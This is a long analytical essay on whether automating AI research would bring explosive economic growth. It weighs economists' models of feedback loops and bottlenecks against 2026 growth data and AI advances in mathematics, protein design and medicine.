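The date of full automation matters less than it seems for the first link, AI speeding up its own improvement, because partial automation is already speeding up research. As AI does a steadily larger share of the work, the feedback could strengthen for years without a single turning point. Full automation would still matter because people would no longer limit the pace.

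The second link, faster growth elsewhere, needs AI that can do research in other fields and then much of the economy's work. The panel's date of around 2050 is for something closer to this than OpenAI's target is. A strong feedback loop could bring the two dates close together, so someone who expects automated AI research in 2028 still needs a view on r before predicting progress in chemistry or farming.

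Cures for disease and an end to poverty, the third link, also need laboratories, clinical trials, factories and governments to act on the results. An automated researcher would start that work, but none of the forecasts in the table covers how long it would take. The fourth link, an income without work, depends on when machines replace enough paid labour to make such an income necessary and produce enough to pay for it. That could begin well before AI can do every job, or long after AI can do all research if employers adopt it slowly.

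Governments may not notice when AI reaches the first milestone. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected that AI companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they do, a government that waits for a public product before preparing for job losses could start months or years late.

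## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Better AI makes a country richer only when people use it to produce or invent something else. Economists usually measure the result by output, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. Some think AI could do part of the work in every industry and laboratory, and that the added income could buy more chips, leading to still more growth. Others think the work AI can't do would soon hold back everything else. The two groups use similar equations but disagree, mostly about how well plentiful AI work can replace scarce human work and how quickly AI will take over the tasks people still do.

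### The condition for explosive growth

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who had simulated the software loop on its own, extended the idea to the whole economy with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide work into four kinds: making goods and services, research on AI software, research on computer chips, and all other research. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

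The amount of work that AI workers can do rises when software improves, when chips improve and when the economy spends more on chips. Suppose it rises by 1 per cent for any reason. Four further gains follow:

- **Software.** If AI does a share f of software research, total research effort rises by f per cent. Software then improves by f/d per cent, where d is the percentage by which effort has to rise to make software 1 per cent better. This d is 1/r, so it is high where ideas have become hard to find.
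- **Chips.** Chip research works in the same way, with its own f and d.
- **Goods and services.** AI workers produce more, and firms invest part of the extra output in ordinary machines and buildings, which produce more again. Output ends up f per cent higher, so the economy can spend f per cent more on chips.
- **Other research.** Technology outside AI and chips improves by f/d per cent. Reinvestment magnifies this gain too, by 1 divided by labour's share of income, which is about 0.6.

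Growth becomes explosive if

f(goods) + f(software)/d(software) + f(chips)/d(chips) + f(other)/(0.6 × d(other)) > 1

The sum on the left is the further percentage rise in AI work that an initial 1 per cent rise causes. If it is 0.5, the next round adds 0.5 per cent, the one after adds 0.25 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero, with the total approaching 2 per cent. If it is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain more simply that, for this to happen, every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

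The values of d come from the record of human research. They are about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research. Over sixty years of rapid improvement in chips, each 1 per cent gain has needed only 0.2 per cent more research effort. In the economy as a whole, a 1 per cent gain has needed 3.1 per cent more. The table shows what each kind of automation adds to the sum.

| What AI does | Goods | Software | Chips | Other research | Sum |
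|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 per cent of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 20 per cent of chip research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All other research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All software research and 5 per cent of the rest | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

So automating about 13 per cent of tasks everywhere is enough, and two thirds of the effect comes from chip research. Automating more than 20 per cent of chip research would be enough on its own.

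If software research is fully automated, the sum is just r. Estimates of r for software range from well below 1 to well above it, so nobody can say whether the sum is above or below 1. Even if r were exactly 1, the chip improvements that people would make anyway would keep growth rising.

Automating every other kind of research would not be enough by itself, because ideas there get harder to find too quickly. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar view in a review of the economics of full automation. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would sharply raise growth in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause it on its own.

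In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth rises slowly at first and then steeply as more tasks are automated. Automating 8 per cent of all tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive. At 8 per cent, each round of gains is 60 per cent as large as the one before, so the effect soon fades. At 12 per cent, each round is 90 per cent as large, so the gains continue for much longer.

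This result depends mostly on the chip figure, which also deserves the most suspicion. The figure comes from decades in which chipmakers kept shrinking the same basic device, and the formula leaves out the years it takes to build a factory for a new design. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* ranks the loops in a similar order, giving the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65 per cent, and the production of more chips about 80 per cent. Those odds draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so they don't independently confirm the result.

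### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent of the work automated everywhere else, simulated output reaches infinity, a singularity in the mathematical sense, within six years.

This result depends mostly on AI fully automating software research. If AI did only 60 per cent of it, the sum would fall from 1.33 to 0.93 and growth would not explode. If the sum were only slightly above 1, Davidson and colleagues note that growth might take many decades to explode.

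The six-year result also assumes that tasks combine in Cobb–Douglas form, where the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. Under this assumption, another 1 per cent of AI work on the automated tasks always raises output by the same percentage, however much is already being done, and tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues say that this assumption helps to produce their low thresholds, that they believe such bottlenecks are important, and that physical limits on building computers could also slow things down. They describe their result as a statement about what is possible.

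The result depends heavily on the assumption that σ is 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 instead, AI does 13 per cent of tasks, and AI work then grows tenfold while human work stays the same. At the start, another 1 per cent of AI work raises the total by 0.13 per cent. Afterwards it raises the total by only 0.015 per cent, because AI work is now abundant relative to human work. Every f in the condition shrinks accordingly, and the sum drops from about 1 to about 0.1. The feedback continues only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

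### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Economists who expect slow growth base their case on such tasks, which they call weak links. The name goes back to a theory that Michael Kremer published in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), cold weather made the shuttle's rubber O-ring seals brittle, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for this. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computers. We each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

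Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, developed the argument with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantity. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP (gross domestic product, the usual measure of output), then output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

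Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, while mental work that a person could do remotely on a computer is roughly a third.

| Unlimited supply of | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GDP up 0.9% | up 2% | up 6% |
| All mental work | up 19% | up 50% | up 238% |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, even unlimited free thinking would make the country only about a fifth richer. The formula shows how much weak links can limit income at one moment. It isn't a forecast, because it holds everything else fixed. It assumes that the office workers whom AI replaces don't move into the remaining jobs, that nobody builds more machines with the extra income, and that the free thinking leads to no inventions.

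Over time the same force appears as Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. As machines make some things cheap and wages rise, work that no machine can do becomes relatively expensive and takes a larger share of spending. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The economy's growth rate then moves towards that of its slowest-growing parts. By contrast, Jones shows in slides from May 2026 that information technology earns only a few per cent of American income, although computers are everywhere, because their prices have fallen so fast.

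Jones had already studied AI in this way with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti summarise that paper, bottlenecks may limit what automation does for growth, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, however, automating the other 95 per cent without limit makes the economy much richer, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

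Much of the support for this argument comes from history. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Many inventions of that period spread through the whole economy, and many automated part of research, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without inventions on that scale, and AI will be the next of them.

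Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if automation had stopped in 1950 and only the existing kinds of machine had kept improving. That fits the idea of weak links, since the gains came from handing machines new tasks. The estimate is fragile, though. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each decade, and they call this their "heroic measurement". The share of growth lost would be 57 per cent with a σ of 0.1 and more than all of it with a σ of 0.5. If automation had really gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines would have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6.

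### Forecasts of slow growth

Jones and Tonetti then model a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and those ideas produce more automation. They consider two scenarios. In one, machines across the economy improve as they have in American business since 1950. In the other, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry.

| | Like all American business | Like the computer industry |
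|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1 is explosive) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth in the first column looks normal because the economy approaches its long-run rate of 19 per cent a year so slowly that nobody alive today would see it get there. In the second column, the feedback is twice as strong as an explosion needs, but the weak links still delay the explosion by decades. Jones's slides from May give somewhat higher figures, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the fast case. He says growth could "explode — but slowly!" and points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty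 years after the first successful demonstrations. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI was likely to take over by the costs it would save on them, and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1 per cent in total. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7 per cent over the decade. Both estimates date from 2024, before AI agents could work for hours without help, and estimates based on the tasks AI can do go out of date as it becomes able to do more. Acemoglu's figure is best read as a baseline for the AI of 2024. The weak-links argument doesn't depend on it, because Jones and Tonetti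 get modest growth even when they assume AI has unlimited ability at a third of the economy's work.

### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

According to Davidson and colleagues, growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for the drag from the old ones. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of how fast that would have to be. While labour's share of income holds steady, and if nothing else changes productivity,

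growth of income per person = improvement in people's own work + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the yearly percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. They put people's own improvement at 0.5 per cent a year, and with σ at 0.3 each point of x is worth 1.43 points of growth. At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, people's share of the tasks halves about every 41 years. To reach growth of 30 per cent, the usual threshold for "explosive", it would have to shrink by about 21 per cent a year and halve every three years or so.

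No whole economy on record has come close to that. In software, though, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling in months, so a halving every few years no longer sounds absurd for work done on a computer. It is harder to imagine in nursing, building or farming, where someone has to make and pay for the robots, and employers and regulators set the pace. Land and natural resources would stay scarce even if it happened.

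Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists what Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever bottleneck cost them most. The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI can't advance faster than the rest of technology. It has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment, and it assumes that AI won't make research itself more efficient. It also doesn't allow for AI helping people within a single task that it can't take over entirely, which may happen in practice. Each omission makes growth slower in the model, and together they cover most of what AI optimists expect to happen. Coey admits that replacing the model would take a better one, which nobody has yet built.

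Some of the disagreement is about when automation will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, finds much of the talk sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because automation would come earlier than Jones allows. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations using a model called GATE, with three added features that slow growth. One is the pessimistic assumption that workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth still became explosive around the point of full automation. With 40 per cent of tasks automated, the simulated world economy grew by 12 per cent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak.

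I find no good reason to rule out either side's value of σ over the long run, but over the next ten years the case for weak links is stronger. It is supported by 150 years of steady growth, while the quick explosions in the other side's models depend on weak bottlenecks or on a pace of automation not yet seen in any economy. The weak-links argument is much less reassuring about what happens after that, since Jones and Tonetti's own fast case also ends in an explosion.

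### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. This was the fastest pace in three years, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), and close to the 4.2 per cent at which Jones and Tonetti's fast case begins. But a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The rate was 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth quarter of that year, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was only 3.4 per cent.

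Much of the strength came from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if its AI never makes anyone more productive. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in information processing equipment, 9.6 per cent in software and 7.5 per cent in research and development. Some of this spending went abroad as chip imports surged, and data centres displaced home building, which fell by 3.3 per cent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

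The loop that Davidson and colleagues describe depends on AI generating the money for its own expansion. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, but investors are paying for much of that growth in the hope of later profits. Reuters reports that economists think business investment could slow as investors look more closely at AI companies' valuations.

Output per hour of work is a better test of whether AI is making the economy more productive. American productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but by 2.1 per cent over the year, as the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also shows. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. The increase of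 0.7 points matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate, but the faster growth began before companies used much generative AI, and the period includes a pandemic. Productivity grew no faster in the past year, when AI was most capable, than it has on average since 2019.

Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, AI that took over 13 per cent of tasks would cut labour's income share by 13 per cent, from 60 per cent to about 52. The similarity between these figures is weak evidence of AI automation, because the official series covers only part of the economy and began falling well before modern AI. If automation were nearing Davidson and colleagues' threshold, productivity growth should also be rising from year to year, and so far it has not been.

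## Which scientific and social problems more intelligence would solve

Cures for common diseases found by AI could benefit a country enormously even if its economy kept growing at 2 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent would not rule out war. Whether AI can solve a problem depends largely on what has to happen after someone thinks of an answer. Mathematicians who have a proof only need to check it. Drug developers have to make the compound and test it in patients, sometimes for years. A government with a sound plan for cheaper housing still has to persuade homeowners, who would lose money if it worked.

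### Where thinking is nearly enough

In 2026 AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics by the dozen. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Such counts are rough. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a well-known list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of them had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. But miscounting could hardly explain a change as large as the one in 2026.

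On 6 October OpenAI published over 700 papers by an unreleased model. The company had given it about 4,000 problems, and it solved at least 372 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. A month earlier the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that 90 of the problems solved in October were among the top 500 open problems in mathematics and that the model got a single prompt for most problems.

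The model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems. A low success rate matters less in mathematics than in bridge building, because a wrong proof wastes only the time it takes to find the mistake, and a computer can often do the checking. OpenAI supplied computer-checkable code for 127 of the 372 problems. It soon withdrew three papers, none of which had such code.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge pointed Claude towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The version for computer checking ran to about 17 million lines, and specialists in Lean, a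 language for checking proofs, certified it within a day.

Some of the new results are about computing itself, such as how fast two square grids of numbers (matrices) can be multiplied. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.3713, but the last six improvements together had reduced it by only 0.0024. OpenAI's October result lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large as those six combined. In November the company released a proof that no method can do better, although many researchers had expected that the exponent could be lowered to 2. More intelligence can therefore also be used to prove that a goal is impossible.

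For matrices with 10,000 rows, the new exponent alone would cut the steps to about a third. But an exponent describes only how the work grows with size, and leaves out overheads that can cancel the gain at any size people actually use. An assessment that Mowshowitz quotes found no case yet where the method is faster in practice. Another of the October results cuts the steps in the Fourier transform, a standard tool for processing signals, from about n log n to n (log n)^0.9999999999999, which saves less than one part in a trillion with a trillion data points. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of these results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he still thinks it a mistake to dismiss such work, because people who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them.

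Human understanding of mathematics now lags behind proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the Riemann proof but noted that no human yet fully understood it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others have since cut the checked version to 300,000 lines and that leading mathematicians are starting to follow it. The article also suggests that progress could slow, because mathematicians have always found new questions while struggling with old ones, and a machine that answers everything at once might leave them with little to ask. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines progress stalling even though AI is far better at mathematics than people, but he stresses that this isn't a prediction. An AI that was good at choosing questions would avoid the problem, but nobody has a clear score to train it on, as with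 judgement in AI research.

### Whether discovery has sped up elsewhere

In August 2026 METR examined records of discovery in several fields for a change of pace since January, and found the sharpest acceleration in software security (*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). Researchers reported 9 security flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. AI found many of the extra flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly.

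METR thought mathematics had probably sped up too, but it saw no clear change in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, one of which was the exponent for matrix multiplication. Less than two months later OpenAI's result made that entry out of date, so there is good reason to be careful with the other six. Still, they show that easy checking isn't enough by itself. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013. Any change to it can be tested automatically, yet by August a language model had contributed only one, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster. METR suggests that people may have spent less money on applying AI to such problems, that the problems may suit it less, or that companies may keep their discoveries secret. There may also be little left to find in a program that experts have been tuning for so long.

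None of METR's records covers laboratory science. METR says physicists, chemists and biologists are hard to score because they judge each other's work by its quality. Paper counts are an easy but poor substitute. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a study in which scientists who used AI wrote about 30 per cent more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't, with no loss of quality. But Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which examined a large sample of preprints in June, found that papers contained no more results than before. Output per author had risen, mostly because papers had more co-authors. Theorems in mathematics papers had no fewer errors.

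### Amodei's case for fast progress in biology

Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist before he worked on AI, gives the most detailed optimistic account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could and couldn't do.

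Amodei applies the economists' idea of a bottleneck and lists five things that could hold research back once intelligence is plentiful:

- Time in the outside world. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Predictability. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can now.
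- Human permission and cooperation. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes rightly. Amodei blames regulation or misplaced fear for the limited use of nuclear power.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first. Only the physical laws are absolute, and over time AI would find ways around most of the other limits, for instance by developing cell cultures that replace slow animal experiments.

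Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology may come from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes, so a cleverer reader of the literature might have seen it sooner. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time. From this he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others.

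The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because it relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and biologists in the 1980s had no way to know which one would matter. A more intelligent scientist would have had more good guesses, but would still have needed experiments to find out which were right.

Amodei's forecasts for particular diseases are also more ambitious than his general one. He expects that deaths from cancer could fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace it would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95 per cent, so compressing a century of progress into a decade wouldn't quite be enough. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster research can't speed up. His suggestion that human lifespan could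 double to about 150 has a similar weakness. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but, as he says, mostly because fewer children died.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, expects that hundreds of millions of AI workers could join the world's 10 million or so scientists. It thinks a century of progress in technology generally, not only in biology, might take less than ten years, as if every discovery of the twentieth century had been made between 1900 and 1910. It adds that these digital scientists would soon need robots, because they couldn't do physical work.

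Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and his 5-to-10-year period begins when it arrives. Nobody can test the whole forecast yet, but the early steps of drug development already offer some evidence.

### From a protein that binds to a drug that works

Proteins carry out much of the activity in living cells, and many drugs are proteins that attach to another protein and block it. To design one, a scientist has to choose a three-dimensional shape and then a chain of chemical building blocks that will fold into it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can do both, using only reasoning and code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that specialised biology models need expert handling and often extra training for a new kind of task, while a general model needs only a new prompt.

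In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets of medical interest. Specialised models then proposed the chemical sequences and helped choose which ones to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and one for another. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher rates, although the rate depends on how strictly scientists filter the designs before testing and what they count as binding.

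Anthropic's models did better on a different set of targets. The testing company Adaptyv Bio found that 354 of 1,320 proteins designed by Claude (26.8 per cent) bound to their targets. Claude had at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. The two AI companies used different targets and tests, so their rates don't show which model is better.

One success in nine is enough at this stage, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If the rate were the same for every target, 20 designs would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one that binds. OpenAI's model had a similar success rate, 9 per cent, on its mathematics problems, but a correct answer in mathematics needs no further work. A protein that binds in a dish may still do nothing useful in the body, or may harm it.

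Clinical trials take much longer. Amodei thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, and the statistics of trial size support this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, a two-group trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. That is 1,600 patients per group if d is 0.1 but 64 if d is 0.5, so designing more effective drugs could save years that faster paperwork would not.

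Amodei's example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months. They were a favourable case because infections were so common that the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed up within months, and because governments paid for factories before the results were in. Testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might take years however well it worked, and testing one against ageing might take decades. He hopes that researchers will find early signs in the body that reliably predict such outcomes.

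Even a very effective drug must be tested on many patients to find rare harms. To be reasonably sure that a serious side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company needs to test about 3,000 patients without seeing a single case. Better models of the body could help the company decide where to look, but regulators would have to trust those models before they accepted fewer patients.

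The evidence since 2024 supports Amodei's view of how much intelligence can add to the design of molecules. It doesn't yet show whether trials and laboratory work could keep up with faster design, as he mainly claims.

### When the cure already exists

A short course of pills usually cures malaria if the patient gets it in time, and treated bed nets prevent many cases. The disease still kills more than half a million people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Several things are missing, and more intelligence would help with some of them much more than others:

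| What is missing | In the case of malaria | What better AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Vaccines need several doses, and the parasite evolves resistance to drugs | A vaccine that works after one dose, and new drugs |
| Money | Clinics run out of tests and pills, and families can't afford the journey | Cheaper production and a better choice of where to spend |
| Consent | Some people distrust vaccines or don't use their nets | Clearer information, which people may still reject |
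| Institutions | Corrupt or understaffed health services lose supplies | Better forecasts and delivery plans, but not honest officials |

Amodei's best argument about delivery is that research can sometimes remove the step at which institutions fail. People can catch malaria again and again, and every infection needs a new treatment, so a health service has to keep reaching the same villages. A much less competent health service could deliver a vaccine that worked after one dose, with far fewer visits and far less money.

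More intelligence can also produce solutions that bypass individual consent. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so a few altered mosquitoes could spread it through a wild population and wipe out the carriers of malaria. Nobody would have to take a pill or let a nurse into their home, but people in the area couldn't refuse the intervention. Because mosquitoes cross borders, governments would have to agree on a single decision that is hard to reverse.

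Amodei notes that a worldwide campaign eliminated smallpox in the 1970s and that polio is down to fewer than 100 cases a year. The last cases can be hard to eliminate. Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, but in recent years the disease has persisted in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and distrust keep vaccinators away from some children. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, which is reasonable for single-dose treatments but optimistic for anything that needs a working hospital.

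He is less confident about poverty. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in 5 to 10 years. China's income per person is about $13,000, so reaching it would take just over ten years at 20 per cent, or about twelve if the population kept growing by 2 to 3 per cent a year. The fastest-growing East Asian economies reached about 10 per cent a year.

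Amodei also warns that automation could hurt countries that have not yet industrialised. Several countries escaped poverty by selling goods made by low-wage workers, and robots in rich countries might make those goods for less. Poor families can gain from money as well as from inventions. Governments and charities already know how to send them cash, and the main obstacles are a lack of funds and of the will to spend them.

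### Problems without an agreed solution

Everyone agrees what success against malaria would be, but many social problems have no such agreed goal, as Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or playing chess. The way people define a wicked problem already favours a kind of answer. Someone who sees poverty as a lack of money will propose income as the remedy, while someone who sees it as a lack of skills will propose schooling. A wicked problem also has no clear end point, and its solutions can be judged better or worse but not true or false. Planners can't experiment freely, because a motorway or a housing estate changes people's lives even if it turns out to be a mistake.

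For this reason Rittel and Webber doubted that more expertise could solve such problems. AI also has no clear score to learn from on a wicked problem until people agree on what to count. The distinction isn't absolute, though, because planners who disagree about what a good city is could still agree that a certain tunnel costs too much, and AI could make it cheaper.

Housing shows how much of a social problem better technology may leave unsolved. If construction makes up 40 per cent of a flat's price, and land and planning permission make up the rest, robots that halved construction costs would lower the price by at most 20 per cent. Landowners could keep part of that saving by charging more for sites. To lower prices further, a city would have to allow more building. That would benefit tenants but reduce the value of existing owners' homes, and even an AI that understood this conflict perfectly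 couldn't remove it.

Technology can do more about climate change, because much of the resistance to acting is about cost. Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and says this would answer many of the objections. Solar power supports his view. The price of panels fell by around 90 per cent in the 2010s, and countries with weak climate policies installed them because they were cheap. Carbon removal would need public money or a legal duty however cheap it became, because whoever pays for it gets the same climate as everyone else.

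In a conflict, extra intelligence can cancel out because both sides have it. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will promote peace or democracy as he thinks it will improve health. AI could give authoritarian governments better propaganda and surveillance, and he thinks democracies will have to fight for the outcome they want.

### Slow adoption, and the case that AI could speed it up

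In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly cautious about the whole economy, and compare AI to electricity. By "normal" they mean that people will control AI as a tool and that its effects, though important, will take decades. They distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products, and expect use to spread most slowly. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. The two expect organisations to be especially slow, often rightly, where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

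The breakthroughs in mathematics don't count against this view, because a proof doesn't depend on people adopting it. Medicine may be a partial exception. Amodei notes that drugs are slow to develop, but that doctors and patients generally use them once they exist.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same argument to a future with far more capable machines. Suppose someone tells an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It might hire other AI systems to build data centres, mine the metals and supply the power, in transactions worth trillions of dollars that involve hardly any people. To deliver the cure, it would still have to deal with biology, property rights, the law and human judgements about acceptable risk.

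The strongest reply is that abundance and intelligence would change the institutions too. Much political conflict is about who pays, and it is easier to settle when there is less to pay. The government of a richer country can compensate the losers from a reform more generously. The institutions that now cause delay could also use AI. Amodei suggests that it could help people get every benefit they are entitled to, help groups of citizens find common ground, and improve the system of clinical trials. Technologik recommends using AI throughout government for similar reasons. It cites the Indian drug industry of the 1990s as an example of getting around an obstacle. The industry invented much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but it needed years of trial and error and of dealing with regulators.

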